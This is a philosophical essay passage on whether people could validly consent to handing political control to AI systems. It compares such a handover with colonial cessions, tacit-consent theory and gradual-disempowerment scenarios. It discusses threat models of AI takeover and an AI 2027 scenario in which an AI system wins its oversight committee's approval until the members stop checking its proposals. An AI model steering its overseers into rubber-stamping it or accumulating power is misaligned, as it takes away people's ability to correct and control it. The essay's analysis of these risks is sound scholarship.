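The General Assembly already had a standard it could have applied, its Resolution 1541, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960). The resolution lists three ways for a colony to reach full self-government: independence, free association with another state, or integration into one. The people may choose free association through "informed and democratic processes", and they must remain free to change it later. The resolution includes no way out of integration and sets stricter conditions for it. The territory must already have free political institutions and have reached an advanced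 stage of self-government. Its people must choose integration "with full knowledge of the change in their status", in an impartial vote open to every adult. Afterwards they must have the same rights as other citizens, including an equal chance to take part in government.

West Papua did not meet these conditions. Newfoundland nearly did, twelve years before the resolution existed. Every adult could vote, and Newfoundlanders became Canadian citizens with seats in the Canadian parliament, but before the vote they had lacked free political institutions of their own since 1934.

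A handover at the third rung, where AIs govern, fits neither of the two ways of joining another state unless its terms are unusual. It could resemble free association if people could revise or end it, and integration only if people had an equal share in governing alongside the AIs. Most proposals for AI rule appeal to their supporters because people would not have an equal share.

Under Article 10 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), a government may not relocate an indigenous people without its free, prior and informed consent, an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. "Prior" means before the decision, and the Navy would have failed that requirement because the Joint Chiefs had picked Bikini about two weeks before Wyatt asked. For most other laws and projects, governments must consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent.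 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, concluded in 2009 that this falls short of a general veto, though he thought governments did need actual agreement to relocate people or to store toxic waste on their land. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but under its relocation rule a large majority elsewhere in the country cannot consent on behalf of the people who have to leave, whereas in a national referendum it could outvote them.

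### Agreements made under force or authority

Under Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing its representative personally. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia. In Berlin in March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, Hácha collapsed, and before dawn he signed a declaration placing the Czech people under German protection. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force against the other in breach of the UN Charter. Going along with such a treaty afterwards does not make it valid. By contrast, under Article 45 a state can lose its right to object to a treaty obtained by fraud or bribery if it knows the facts and acquiesces.

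At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would cast doubt on too many treaties, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Article 52 would therefore not have helped Newfoundland, which was under pressure from debt. It also would not void a handover that a government accepted because of an arms race or a collapsing economy, unless somebody had threatened an attack.

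Mauritius raised a different problem, because it was still a British colony when it agreed to give up the Chagos Archipelago. Britain governed the islands as part of Mauritius and wanted to keep them so that the United States could build a military base on the largest one, Diego Garcia. In September 1965 the colony's premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, was in London for talks on its future. He wanted to lease the islands instead of giving them up. According to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), two British ministers concluded that if he didn't agree, they would have to detach the islands by force.

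On 23 September Ramgoolam agreed in principle, in return for up to £3 million and Britain's promise to return the islands when it no longer needed the facilities there. The next day Britain announced that it favoured independence for Mauritius. Nobody consulted the islanders, and by 1973 Britain had removed them all.

The International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019) rejected the agreement. The judges wrote that "it is not possible to talk of an international agreement" when one party was under the authority of the other. They said consent in such a situation needs "heightened scrutiny", and found that the detachment had not rested on the free and genuine will of the people. They based this on the fact that Britain held nearly all power in the colony, including the power to decide when it would become independent, and not on a finding that Britain had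 threatened Ramgoolam.

The Chagos opinion is only advisory, and the judges confined it to decolonisation. Klabbers (2019) argues that the court narrowed the right to self-determination to fit decolonisation, and left other peoples with little more than a right to be heard when their fate is at stake. A lawyer therefore could not simply cite the opinion against an AI government. Its reasoning about consent still makes sense well beyond colonies, because people who depend on someone else for nearly everything are badly placed to refuse what that party asks.

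### From colonial powers to AI systems

Suppose AI systems already ran a country's power grid, food supply and army, and the government then asked voters to give the AIs political authority as well. Those voters would be in something like Ramgoolam's position. They might agree sincerely and without being threatened, but they could hardly say no to systems that could overpower them and that they could not live without. By the Chagos standard, their consent would need much closer examination than a vote taken before they became dependent on the AIs.

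Promises to return power would be no safer than those in the historical cases. Britain decided when Newfoundland was ready to govern itself, and it still decides whether the base on Diego Garcia is needed. The United States decided when Bikini was safe. A promise that AIs will give power back "once the emergency is over" has the same defect if the AIs, or the company that runs them, judge when the emergency has ended. A fixed date or an independent judge would be better. But Mauritius had to wait more than fifty years for an outside court to hear its case, and the American seat was empty when the Marshall Islands' complaint reached the Human Rights Council in October 2026. After a worldwide handover, there might be no outside court.

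Colonial powers wanted land and bases for themselves, whereas a well-designed successor would want to serve people. That would make it a better guardian, but much of the harm in these cases did not require greed. Newfoundland's commissioners improved public health, but nobody could vote them out. At Bikini, families went back to radioactive land partly because of a wrong estimate of how much coconut they ate.

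One difference between a cession and an AI handover is that people will build the stronger party to the handover. They can test it, change its training and refuse to finish it, whereas the Māori chiefs at Waitangi couldn't redesign the British Empire before signing. This is a large advantage, but it belongs mainly to the few companies that build the successor. A successor made in California would reach a farmer in Kenya or a nurse in Peru much as the British reached Fiji, with its character already decided by others.

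The other difference is that the successor may not exist when people are asked to agree to it. In that case they could not negotiate with it or get any promises from it. Its makers could offer assurances, but like Wyatt's, these would depend on tests nobody had run. Cakobau at least knew that Britain ruled other peoples and could ask how it had treated them. But refusing early would be much more effective than refusal was for any of the peoples in these cases. Hawaiians could petition against annexation, but the United States still had the power to annex them. If people everywhere refused before anyone had built a successor, no stronger party would exist to overrule them.

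People therefore tend to understand a handover only after they have lost the freedom to refuse it. The Bikini islanders learned what the bombs did only after the bombs had destroyed what the islanders were giving up. The best time to ask for consent would be once people had thoroughly tested the AI systems but could still switch them off and manage without them. That period might last only a few years, and people could easily fail to notice when it ended.

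## Silence and small steps as consent

A handover might happen without any treaty or vote. People could pass tasks to AI systems one at a time, each for an ordinary reason, until the systems were making most of the decisions that matter. Someone would then say that people had consented, since they had chosen the software, used it every day and never complained.

### Living under a government

John Locke faced a similar problem, because he based political power on consent and no English government had ever asked each of its subjects for it. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he answers that consent can be tacit, meaning that a person gives it without saying or signing anything. In Locke's view, anyone who has possessions in a government's territory, or enjoys any part of it, consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. He applies this to landowners, a lodger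 who stays for a week and even someone travelling freely on the highway. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, from a course on moral philosophy, applies it to taxes, because people who choose to live in a society tacitly agree to the tax laws that its majority passes.

By the same reasoning, anyone who drove on roads that AI systems managed would have consented to be ruled by them. But in section 121 Locke says that a person who has consented only tacitly may give up his property, leave and join another commonwealth, whereas express consent binds for good. In section 122 he adds that living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make anyone a member of it. So on Locke's account, using AI services could at most oblige people to follow the rules for as long as they used the services, and couldn't give away anything permanently.

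The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), doubted that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. He argued that people can consent by implication only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance because of where they were born. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot freely choose to stay in his country. In Hume's view, the peasant no more consents by staying than a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, if he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

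Some peasants did emigrate, so the comparison was a little unfair to eighteenth-century states. It would fit a worldwide handover better, because there would be no other country to go to. Even before a handover, if people think AI rule is coming whatever they do, nobody can infer their consent from their going along with it.

Hume still thought governments had authority, and that people should obey them because society could not survive otherwise. A defender of AI rule could likewise argue from its benefits, but would then have to stop claiming that people had consented.

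### When silence does count

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives a case where silence plainly is consent. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to the change. Simmons explains that their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, and they know how to object and by when. Objecting is also easy, and nobody will ruin them for it.

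Everyday use of AI doesn't meet the first condition. A woman who lets an AI system sort her email knows she has accepted a company's terms of service, but not that anyone might later cite this as agreement to a transfer of power.

Companies sometimes come close to giving people a clear way to object and a set time to do it. In 2025, before Meta began training AI models on the public posts of its adult users in the European Union, it notified them, offered an objection form and announced a start date of 27 May. Meta didn't claim that people who ignored the notice had consented. EU data protection law doesn't count silence or pre-ticked boxes as consent, so the company relied instead on its "legitimate interest" in the data. The general spread of AI comes with no such form or date. People who object to it can write to a newspaper or join a protest, but they can't find out whether they are early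 or late.

To illustrate the third condition, Simmons imagines a chairman who asks anyone who objects to cut off an arm at the elbow. Avoiding AI is usually much easier than that. A patient who wants only doctors to read her scans might find a hospital that does this now, but she will have to travel further as more hospitals start using AI. Objecting therefore gets harder as AI spreads. AI can also affect her even if she avoids using it. If she writes a job application by hand, the employer may still use software to reject it.

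A translator who refuses to work with AI may lose her income, and a firm that refuses may close. Whether this is coercion depends partly on what they have a right to expect, as in Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts. Either way, going along is poor evidence of agreement, because someone who opposed the change would probably go along too.

Silence is informative only if people who disagreed would have spoken. Suppose half of a population opposes a change, and its supporters say nothing. If nine in ten opponents would speak up, a silent person has about a 9% chance of being an opponent. If one in ten would speak up, the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% for the whole population. Simmons's conditions matter partly because they make opponents more likely to speak.

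### The self-torturer

Even if people expressly agreed to every step of a handover, they may not have consented to the outcome. In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who knowingly agrees to each of a thousand steps and ends up in a condition he would never have agreed to at the start.

Doctors fit the man with a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increases are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was. Then he either stays put or moves up one setting and receives 10,000 dollars. He may never go back down.

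In the first week he compares 0 with 1, feels no difference and takes the money. In the second week he has the same reason to move from 1 to 2. By the tenth year he is in pain, but 501 feels just like 500, so stopping at 500 would cost him 10,000 dollars and spare him no pain he could notice. After about 19 years he reaches 1,000. He has ten million dollars and is in agony, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

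His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting, with its extra money, to the one before it, but prefers the first setting to the last. Quinn thought these preferences were reasonable in themselves and that the man's mistake was to decide week by week. The man should choose a sensible stopping point before he starts, and keep to it even though one more step will then look worth taking.

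The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that some of the steps must make the man worse off, even if he can't detect it by comparing neighbouring settings. This seems right if the value of a step can be measured in money. If he would pay more than ten million dollars to undo a thousand steps, then undoing the average step is worth more to him than the 10,000 dollars he gets for it. He would find this out by comparing each setting with 0 instead of with the previous one. The device lets him do that every week, but people who adopt AI can't spend a trial week in a world without it.

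Suppose that every time people let AI systems take on something new, they give up 1% of the control they still have over public affairs. After 69 steps they have half of it left, after 100 steps a little over a third, and after 300 steps about 5%. Those 300 steps would take 25 years at one a month, or less than six years at one a week.

Control isn't really a single quantity, and some steps add to it. For example, a blind man whose phone reads him his ballot has gained control over public affairs. The calculation is still useful because it shows the total effect, which a person asked about only one step would not have been told about. A doctor who proposes a scan can truthfully say that the radiation dose is tiny. But if she is planning 299 more, the patient needs to know the total dose, because a reasonable patient would think it significant. If she didn't disclose the number of scans, the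 patient's consent to each of the 300 would not be valid.

The self-torturer's choices affect only himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly increases the current on each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they put every victim in agony. People adopting AI are in the position of both the self-torturer and Parfit's torturers. When a company replaces its staff with AI, it puts a little more pressure on its competitors and their employees, who did not agree to that decision.

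### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how small steps could add up to a permanent loss of human control without any AI system trying to seize power. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they depended on people. If machines become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, that dependence ends, and so does the main reason for these systems to serve human interests.

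People influence what firms produce by choosing how to spend their wages. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves money. Once most firms have done so, wages are a small part of all income, and firms earn more by selling to one another, or to AI systems, than to households. People may be richer than before for a while, but they have less influence over what the economy produces.

People have always made their culture's songs, news stories and arguments and passed them on, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them had some difficulty spreading. AI systems could make most of this material, choose who sees it and keep people company. What spreads would then depend less on whether it is good for people.

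Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have to take some notice of what citizens want. A government that got its taxes from AI companies and used AI officials and police could ignore its citizens. Elections might continue, and officials might still sign every document, while the real decisions came from AI systems that nobody could follow closely enough to correct.

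People might try to use one of these systems to protect their position in another, for example by voting for laws that reserve some jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. They suggest limits on how much AI systems may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic procedures, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They think it could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food.

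If they are right, nobody would ever ask for consent, and it would be no particular person's job to ask. Each manager, voter and customer would decide something much smaller.

Later work has concentrated on how the process might begin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Such a team might win by working faster, yet produce work that doesn't reflect its human members' values. The study looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting somebody's beliefs, values or actions. However, users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so their satisfaction at the time is a poor guide to whether they would endorse the result.

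*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts in culture, because people use their culture's values to govern the economy and the state. As support, it claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for that is mixed. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which, for three months around the 2020 US election, thousands of Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. The change had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. But the experiment was short, and everybody else in the country still had the algorithm.

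*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares future states with countries that live on oil, whose governments need little from citizens and have less reason to look after them. The paper overstates this when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens largely lack a say in who governs, which is closer to what a comfortable loss of control would be like. *Position* argues that governments should pass the tax soon, while they still have a reason to care what citizens think.

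### Would people let it happen?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any single person would already be almost powerless if the rest of society united against her, but that this hardly ever happens. He expects many competing AI systems with many human owners, and sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude.

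That would be a good answer to fears of an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the damage to come from competition. Horses lost their place in transport without any collusion among car makers. Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss, since no voter has ever steered an economy. But voters and workers have been able to stop some things collectively, by striking or by removing a government, and they would lose this power if nobody needed their work.

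Other critics rely on law. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that people could live on property and investments, as pensioners do, while the law protected them from stronger AIs as it now protects individuals from stronger neighbours. He compared people to the European aristocracy, which lost power during the Industrial Revolution without its members necessarily becoming worse off. One of the paper's co-authors answered a related argument with a story about monkeys who have loyal human lawyers and own a valuable forest beside a city. The city's businesses and government keep bidding for the land and taxing it, and eventually even the monkeys with investments run out of money. The co-author said he was unsure of this, because it depends on whether groups find it easier or harder to cooperate when all of their members become cleverer at once.

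The aristocracy declined gradually, but some of the steps were put to an express vote. In 1911 the British House of Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up its power to veto laws. The vote was hardly free, because the government had threatened to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords refused. Still, the lords knew what they were giving up and when, and afterwards they could live in a country whose other citizens had much the same needs as they did.

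The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but hardly any that would slow it, and so show people passively watching their own defeat. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, and he thinks they may be better at organising. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform slide less likely.

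His objection makes the forecast less certain and weakens any claim that people have agreed by staying quiet, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death, so the quiet that followed was not consent.

Hollywood writers did better by obtaining an express, written agreement about one small step. In 2023 they went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios may not require them to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. They were able to win these terms because the studios still needed writers.

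### A willing minority and an obliging committee

The computer scientist Andrew Critch thinks that gradual replacement may need the agreement of very few people. In 2024 he estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of a 35% chance of extinction after a sudden loss of control. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to willingly tolerate an economy that no longer needs humans. They would grow more powerful as the process went on, until it replaced them too. He calls such an extinction "effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of humanity.

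Nobody has measured this fraction. Critch bases his expectation partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. From these he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. The people who discuss this with Critch may not be typical of AI developers, let alone of people in general.

The idea that a minority could be enough is easier to defend. Suppose 5% of the economy automates fully and grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The automated part overtakes the rest in about 13 years, or about 20 if it starts at 1%. So 1% of people could be enough to start a handover that the other 99% never chose, even though they would need a few others to join them to stop one under the 99% voting rule discussed earlier.

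But the 1% would need electricity, land, and courts to enforce their contracts, and the majority could withhold these for as long as it controlled the law. Critch wants people to protect industries that serve humans, such as healthcare and farming, and has co-founded a health technology company partly for that reason. So the minority's willingness would be enough only if the majority did nothing, and defenders of the result would presumably describe that inaction as tacit consent.

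Silence can be misleading even when it meets all of Simmons's conditions. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee stops objecting after losing every argument with its AI system. The members know that the system is seeking their approval, they can object whenever they like, objecting takes only time, and nobody punishes them for it.

The system may have been right each time, but from outside, a committee that has checked a hundred good proposals looks the same as one that has stopped checking, and the only party explaining the proposals is the one that wants them approved. Airports partly solve this problem with their own staff by using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, so managers can see who misses them. Somebody could slip bad proposals into the committee's papers in the same way. But if the system is much cleverer than its overseers, other AIs would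 probably have to write the bad proposals, and people would then have to trust those AIs.

Officials can stop checking a machine's decisions long before any machine is cleverer than they are. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a simple program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they got. A clerk formally approved every decision and was free to change the program's result, but clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. According to people who studied the system, clerks were short of time and worried about having to justify a change to their superiors.

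European judges have since disregarded this kind of formality. EU law restricts decisions with legal effects that a machine makes alone, unless a statute or contract allows them or the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to a German credit agency, which had argued that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied on it heavily.

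### Points where people could vote

Bentham's Bulldog is much more relaxed about gradual change. He compares it to each generation taking over from the last without anyone deciding to hand over power, a comparison Robin Hanson also makes. Parents usually disagree with some of their children's values, he says, but most would still oppose locking in their own.

One generation replaces another without a vote, mainly because older people retire and die, which no vote could prevent. A gradual handover to AI, by contrast, might take power from 35-year-olds who expected to live another 50 years. Parents also spend two decades raising the people who will replace them. Their children then live much as they did, with the same needs for food, work and company, while AI successors might have none of these needs.

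He also argues that even a slow process will include some definite decisions. AI systems could do much of the work and take part in cultural life without a handover having taken place, because somebody would still have to give them control of the legal system. He uses this to show that people could check at that point whether the AIs met his six conditions. People could also be asked for their consent then.

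Control of the legal system is several decisions, and voters could answer a clear question about each.

| Decision | Question for voters | What a "no" would preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Property | May AI systems own assets and sue in their own name? | Human ownership of whatever AIs run |
| Judgment | May an AI court decide cases with no appeal to a human judge? | A person who can overrule the system |
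| Office | May an AI hold a post with legal powers? | An official whom voters can remove |
| Force | May AI police or soldiers act without a human order? | People's ability to resist |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating even a great many decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment while people still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This suggests that such votes would need to take place before people lost any of these. Bentham's Bulldog's vote on the legal system might come too late, because AIs would already be running much of the economy and voters might be too dependent on them to refuse.

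Governments have already taken some small steps of this kind. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would take over public procurement and make it free of corruption. Voters had re-elected his party four months before the announcement. Albania's constitution has no provision for a minister who isn't a person, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for the system, and the appointment transferred no legal authority. The appointment was unusually visible for an explicit decision about AI in office, and the opposition protested against it in parliament, but the public had no vote on it.

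The government of the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It has also set up an office that uses AI to help draft and revise laws. Few Emiratis can vote to approve or reject either measure.

In 2023, elected councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The member who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. The ordinance was harmless, but if elected members pass laws that AI systems write, and judges sign opinions that AI systems draft, control of the legal system could shift to AI without the definite decision that Bentham's Bulldog expects.

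Separate votes would also leave the self-torturer's problem unsolved, because people could agree to let AIs own property, then judge cases, then hold office, each time for good reasons, without ever approving the combination. Quinn advised fixing the stopping point beforehand. A constitution could do this by listing the powers that no AI may hold, or by requiring a vote once AI systems decided a stated share of court cases. The ballot could compare the proposed change with the position at the start as well as with last year's.

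Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 set one such limit by passing laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. If nobody in those states acts, the ban stays in place, and a legislature that wanted to change it would have to repeal the law openly. People who want the change therefore have to speak first, whereas Simmons's board members had to speak to stop the chairman. But the laws don't stop a human owner from letting an AI system make every decision for a company, which can already own property and sue.

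## Giving up control for good, or only lending it

Utah's legislature can repeal its ban on AI personhood at any time, but whether people could reverse a handover to AI depends on whether they delegated control or alienated it. A woman who gives her solicitor the power to sell her house has delegated that power. He acts for her, must account for the money, and must stop if she dismisses him. If she sells him the house, she has alienated it and can't get it back by changing her mind. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a people may alienate its power to govern itself.

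### Whether a people can give itself away

Hugo Grotius thought a people could give up control for good. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), he notes that Hebrew and Roman law both let a man sell himself into slavery, and asks why a people may not likewise submit to a ruler and keep no part of the right to govern. He adds that people may choose a form of government as they choose a way of life, even if others think the choice a poor one. The ancient geographer Strabo records such a choice. When the royal family of Cappadocia, in what is now Turkey, died out, the Romans offered the Cappadocians self-government, but they replied that they couldn't bear it and asked for a king.

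Rousseau rejected the comparison between a people submitting to a king and a man selling himself into slavery. He argued in *The Social Contract* that the slave at least gets his keep, while the people get nothing because a king lives off his subjects. This objection is weak against AI rule, since successors might feed and cure everybody. Rousseau's better argument is that someone who gives up every right also gives up the right to whatever she was promised in return. If people accepted AI rule in exchange for medicine and the medicine stopped coming, they could ask for it, but they would have no right to it and no court to hear them.

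Rousseau also argued that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, because they are born free and their liberty belongs to them.

In section 141 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that a legislature cannot transfer its power, because the people appointed it "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". By this argument, a parliament could not hand lawmaking over to AI systems. The people themselves could appoint AI legislators, but Locke doesn't think they could do it irrevocably, because under section 149 the community always keeps the power to remove a legislature that betrays its trust. His underlying reason is that nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has the right to destroy or enslave himself, because human beings belong to God, so anyone who doesn't share his religion needs another reason.

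### Contracts to become a slave

John Stuart Mill made a secular argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. Mill wrote that it is not freedom "to be allowed to alienate his freedom". The reason for respecting the man's choices is his liberty, and this choice would end it.

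The law lets people make other irreversible choices, such as sterilisation. But a sterilised woman still runs her own life, whereas a slave has given someone else all his later choices. Life under AI government could fall between the two. A citizen who still chose her job, her friends and her religion would hardly be a slave, so Mill's argument doesn't rule out every handover at the third rung of the ladder, political and economic rule. The argument is stronger if the AIs could later take those freedoms away and nobody could stop them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's will.

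Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asks whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and answers, "I believe that it would." On this view, if a person's life is his own, the state should not stop him from selling it when it lets him rent it out. This is a serious reply, and it makes Mill's rule look like a protection we normally give only to children.

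The historian Ted Maris-Wolf found more than a hundred free African Americans in Virginia who proposed their own enslavement between 1854 and 1864, and some proposed their children's too. Virginia required freed people to leave the state, and many petitioners had enslaved relatives there whom they would have had to leave behind. So these people made the bargain that Nozick would permit, but they made it under a threat from the state. Nozick would condemn the expulsion law too, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that anyone who sees such a contract should first ask what was wrong with the alternatives.

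Nozick's principle also helps advocates of a handover less than it seems to, because it lets a person sell only herself. A majority that transferred everyone's self-government would be selling what belonged to the minority, so a consistent libertarian would require the consent of every person affected, which nobody could obtain.

The economist and philosopher David Ellerman thinks consent to alienation fails for a different reason. In "Inalienable Rights" (2010) he contrasts a person's agency with a tool. The owner of a van can hand it over, and the borrower then decides where it goes and answers for any accident. But a person can't hand over her decision-making, however willing she is, because she still has to decide to carry out each order. American courts before the Civil War in effect admitted this when they treated a slave as property until he committed a crime, then punished him as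 a responsible person. Ellerman concludes that a slavery contract is a promise nobody can keep. He thinks the important question about a political settlement is whether people agreed to delegate power or to alienate it, since he considers agreement to alienate it worthless.

Ellerman's argument works well against slavery contracts but only partly against a handover. A citizen under AI rule would still decide whether to obey each law, and no referendum could change that. But a referendum would transfer command of the army, the courts and the tax system. These are more like the van in that they can change hands, which is why a handover is dangerous. Ellerman also thinks his argument rules out ordinary employment contracts, which many readers will take as a sign that it proves too much.

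The distinction between delegating and alienating is useful even without his proof. Bentham's Bulldog says that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff, because voters pass power to the people they elect. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei says that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and he has compared rule by AI with autocracy. The two are describing different transfers of power. An AI government that voters could dismiss at the next election would be something like a parliament. If they couldn't dismiss it, the comparison with autocracy would be fair even if the AIs governed well.

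### People born after the handover

Half the people now alive were born after about 1995. If the people alive then had handed the world to AIs, and births and deaths had been the same since, half the people governed by AIs today would never have had a chance to refuse.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation could give up control for good. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but may not decide who controls it after they die. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so after about 19 years most of the people who had made a law would be gone. Jefferson concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". People now live longer,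 so the same calculation would give about 35 years.

Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts pay for things later generations enjoy, such as a successful defence against conquest, so it is fair for them to share the cost. He added that if all laws lapsed together, nobody would be sure of their property, and factions would fight over what came next. He also argued that people who come of age and don't object have tacitly assented, because otherwise even majority rule would need unanimous approval again whenever somebody grew up. Hume's objections to tacit consent count against this last argument, but the first two are good. Every lasting institution binds the unborn to some extent. Nobody alive chose the border between France and Spain, and a society could never build a railway if it had to wait for future generations to agree.

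Later generations can move a border or tear up a railway, though. In his letter, Jefferson thought this power of repeal was not as good as a law that lapses on its own, because factions and private interests can block a repeal that most people want, whereas a lapsed law needs a new majority to bring it back. People born after a permanent handover could neither repeal it nor wait for it to lapse. Madison's reply therefore justifies founding institutions that later generations can change, and it would justify a handover only if they could change that too.

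Refusing a handover also affects people who don't exist yet. A child born in 2090 might wish that AIs had taken over in time to prevent a war. But if people are still in charge when she grows up, she can campaign for a handover.

### Trial periods, expiry dates and handback

A handover could be temporary, and there are several ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | How power returns to people | Who has to act | Comparable human case |
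|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | AIs govern one area for a set time, and people then judge the results | Whoever judges the trial | A probationary year in a job |
| Expiry date | Power lapses unless people renew it | Supporters of AI rule | Britain's 99-year lease of Hong Kong's New Territories |
| Recall | People vote to take power back | Opponents of AI rule | The vote that removed California's governor in 2003 |
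| Handback | The AIs decide to return it | The AIs | The Panama Canal, which the United States returned in 1999 |

Expiry dates have the advantage Jefferson saw, but the body that votes on renewal has to be independent. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws, even unconstitutional ones. Locke says a legislature can't transfer its power this way. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and their parliament renewed it. They renewed it again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it himself.

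An end date also needs somebody to enforce it. Britain returned the New Territories when its lease ended in 1997, along with Hong Kong Island, which China had ceded permanently. It did so because the colony could hardly have survived without the leased land and China was strong enough to insist. Cuba has wanted Guantánamo Bay back since its revolution, but the lease to the United States has no end date and stops only if both governments agree or the Americans leave.

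In a handback, the AIs return control voluntarily. The 2026 post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers this a real possibility and gives four reasons it might happen. The AIs might conclude that the handover had been a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was exaggerated. They might finish a limited job, such as dealing with a hostile AI, and leave the rest to people. They might find that they couldn't go further without becoming more capable, and couldn't make themselves trustworthy at that level. Or they might discover that their values were wrong and be honest enough to step down. The post concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions while the AIs are in control.

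That is sensible advice, and the first reason is especially interesting because it implies that a good successor would want to correct a lack of consent. The last reason depends on AIs with badly flawed values still being reliable about admitting it, which is a lot to expect. But all four leave the decision with the AIs. People who can only hope for a handback have given their power away rather than lent it, even if they get it back, just as a man who gives away his house and later receives it as a present had no right to it in between.

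Some people may not want a way back at all. In the interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether humanity should bind itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The case for binding is that a power to take back control could be abused. A demagogue could use it to seize the machinery of government, or a majority could use it to take away the rights of digital minds that had lived safely under AI rule for a century.

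However, Odysseus chose which danger to face and how long he would be bound, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Modern self-binding is temporary too. In the Netherlands, a person with a recurring mental illness can ask in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse during a crisis, and she can change her instructions when she recovers. After a permanent handover, people would never regain control and be able to say whether giving it up had been wise. The handover would also bind their descendants, who never consented to it.

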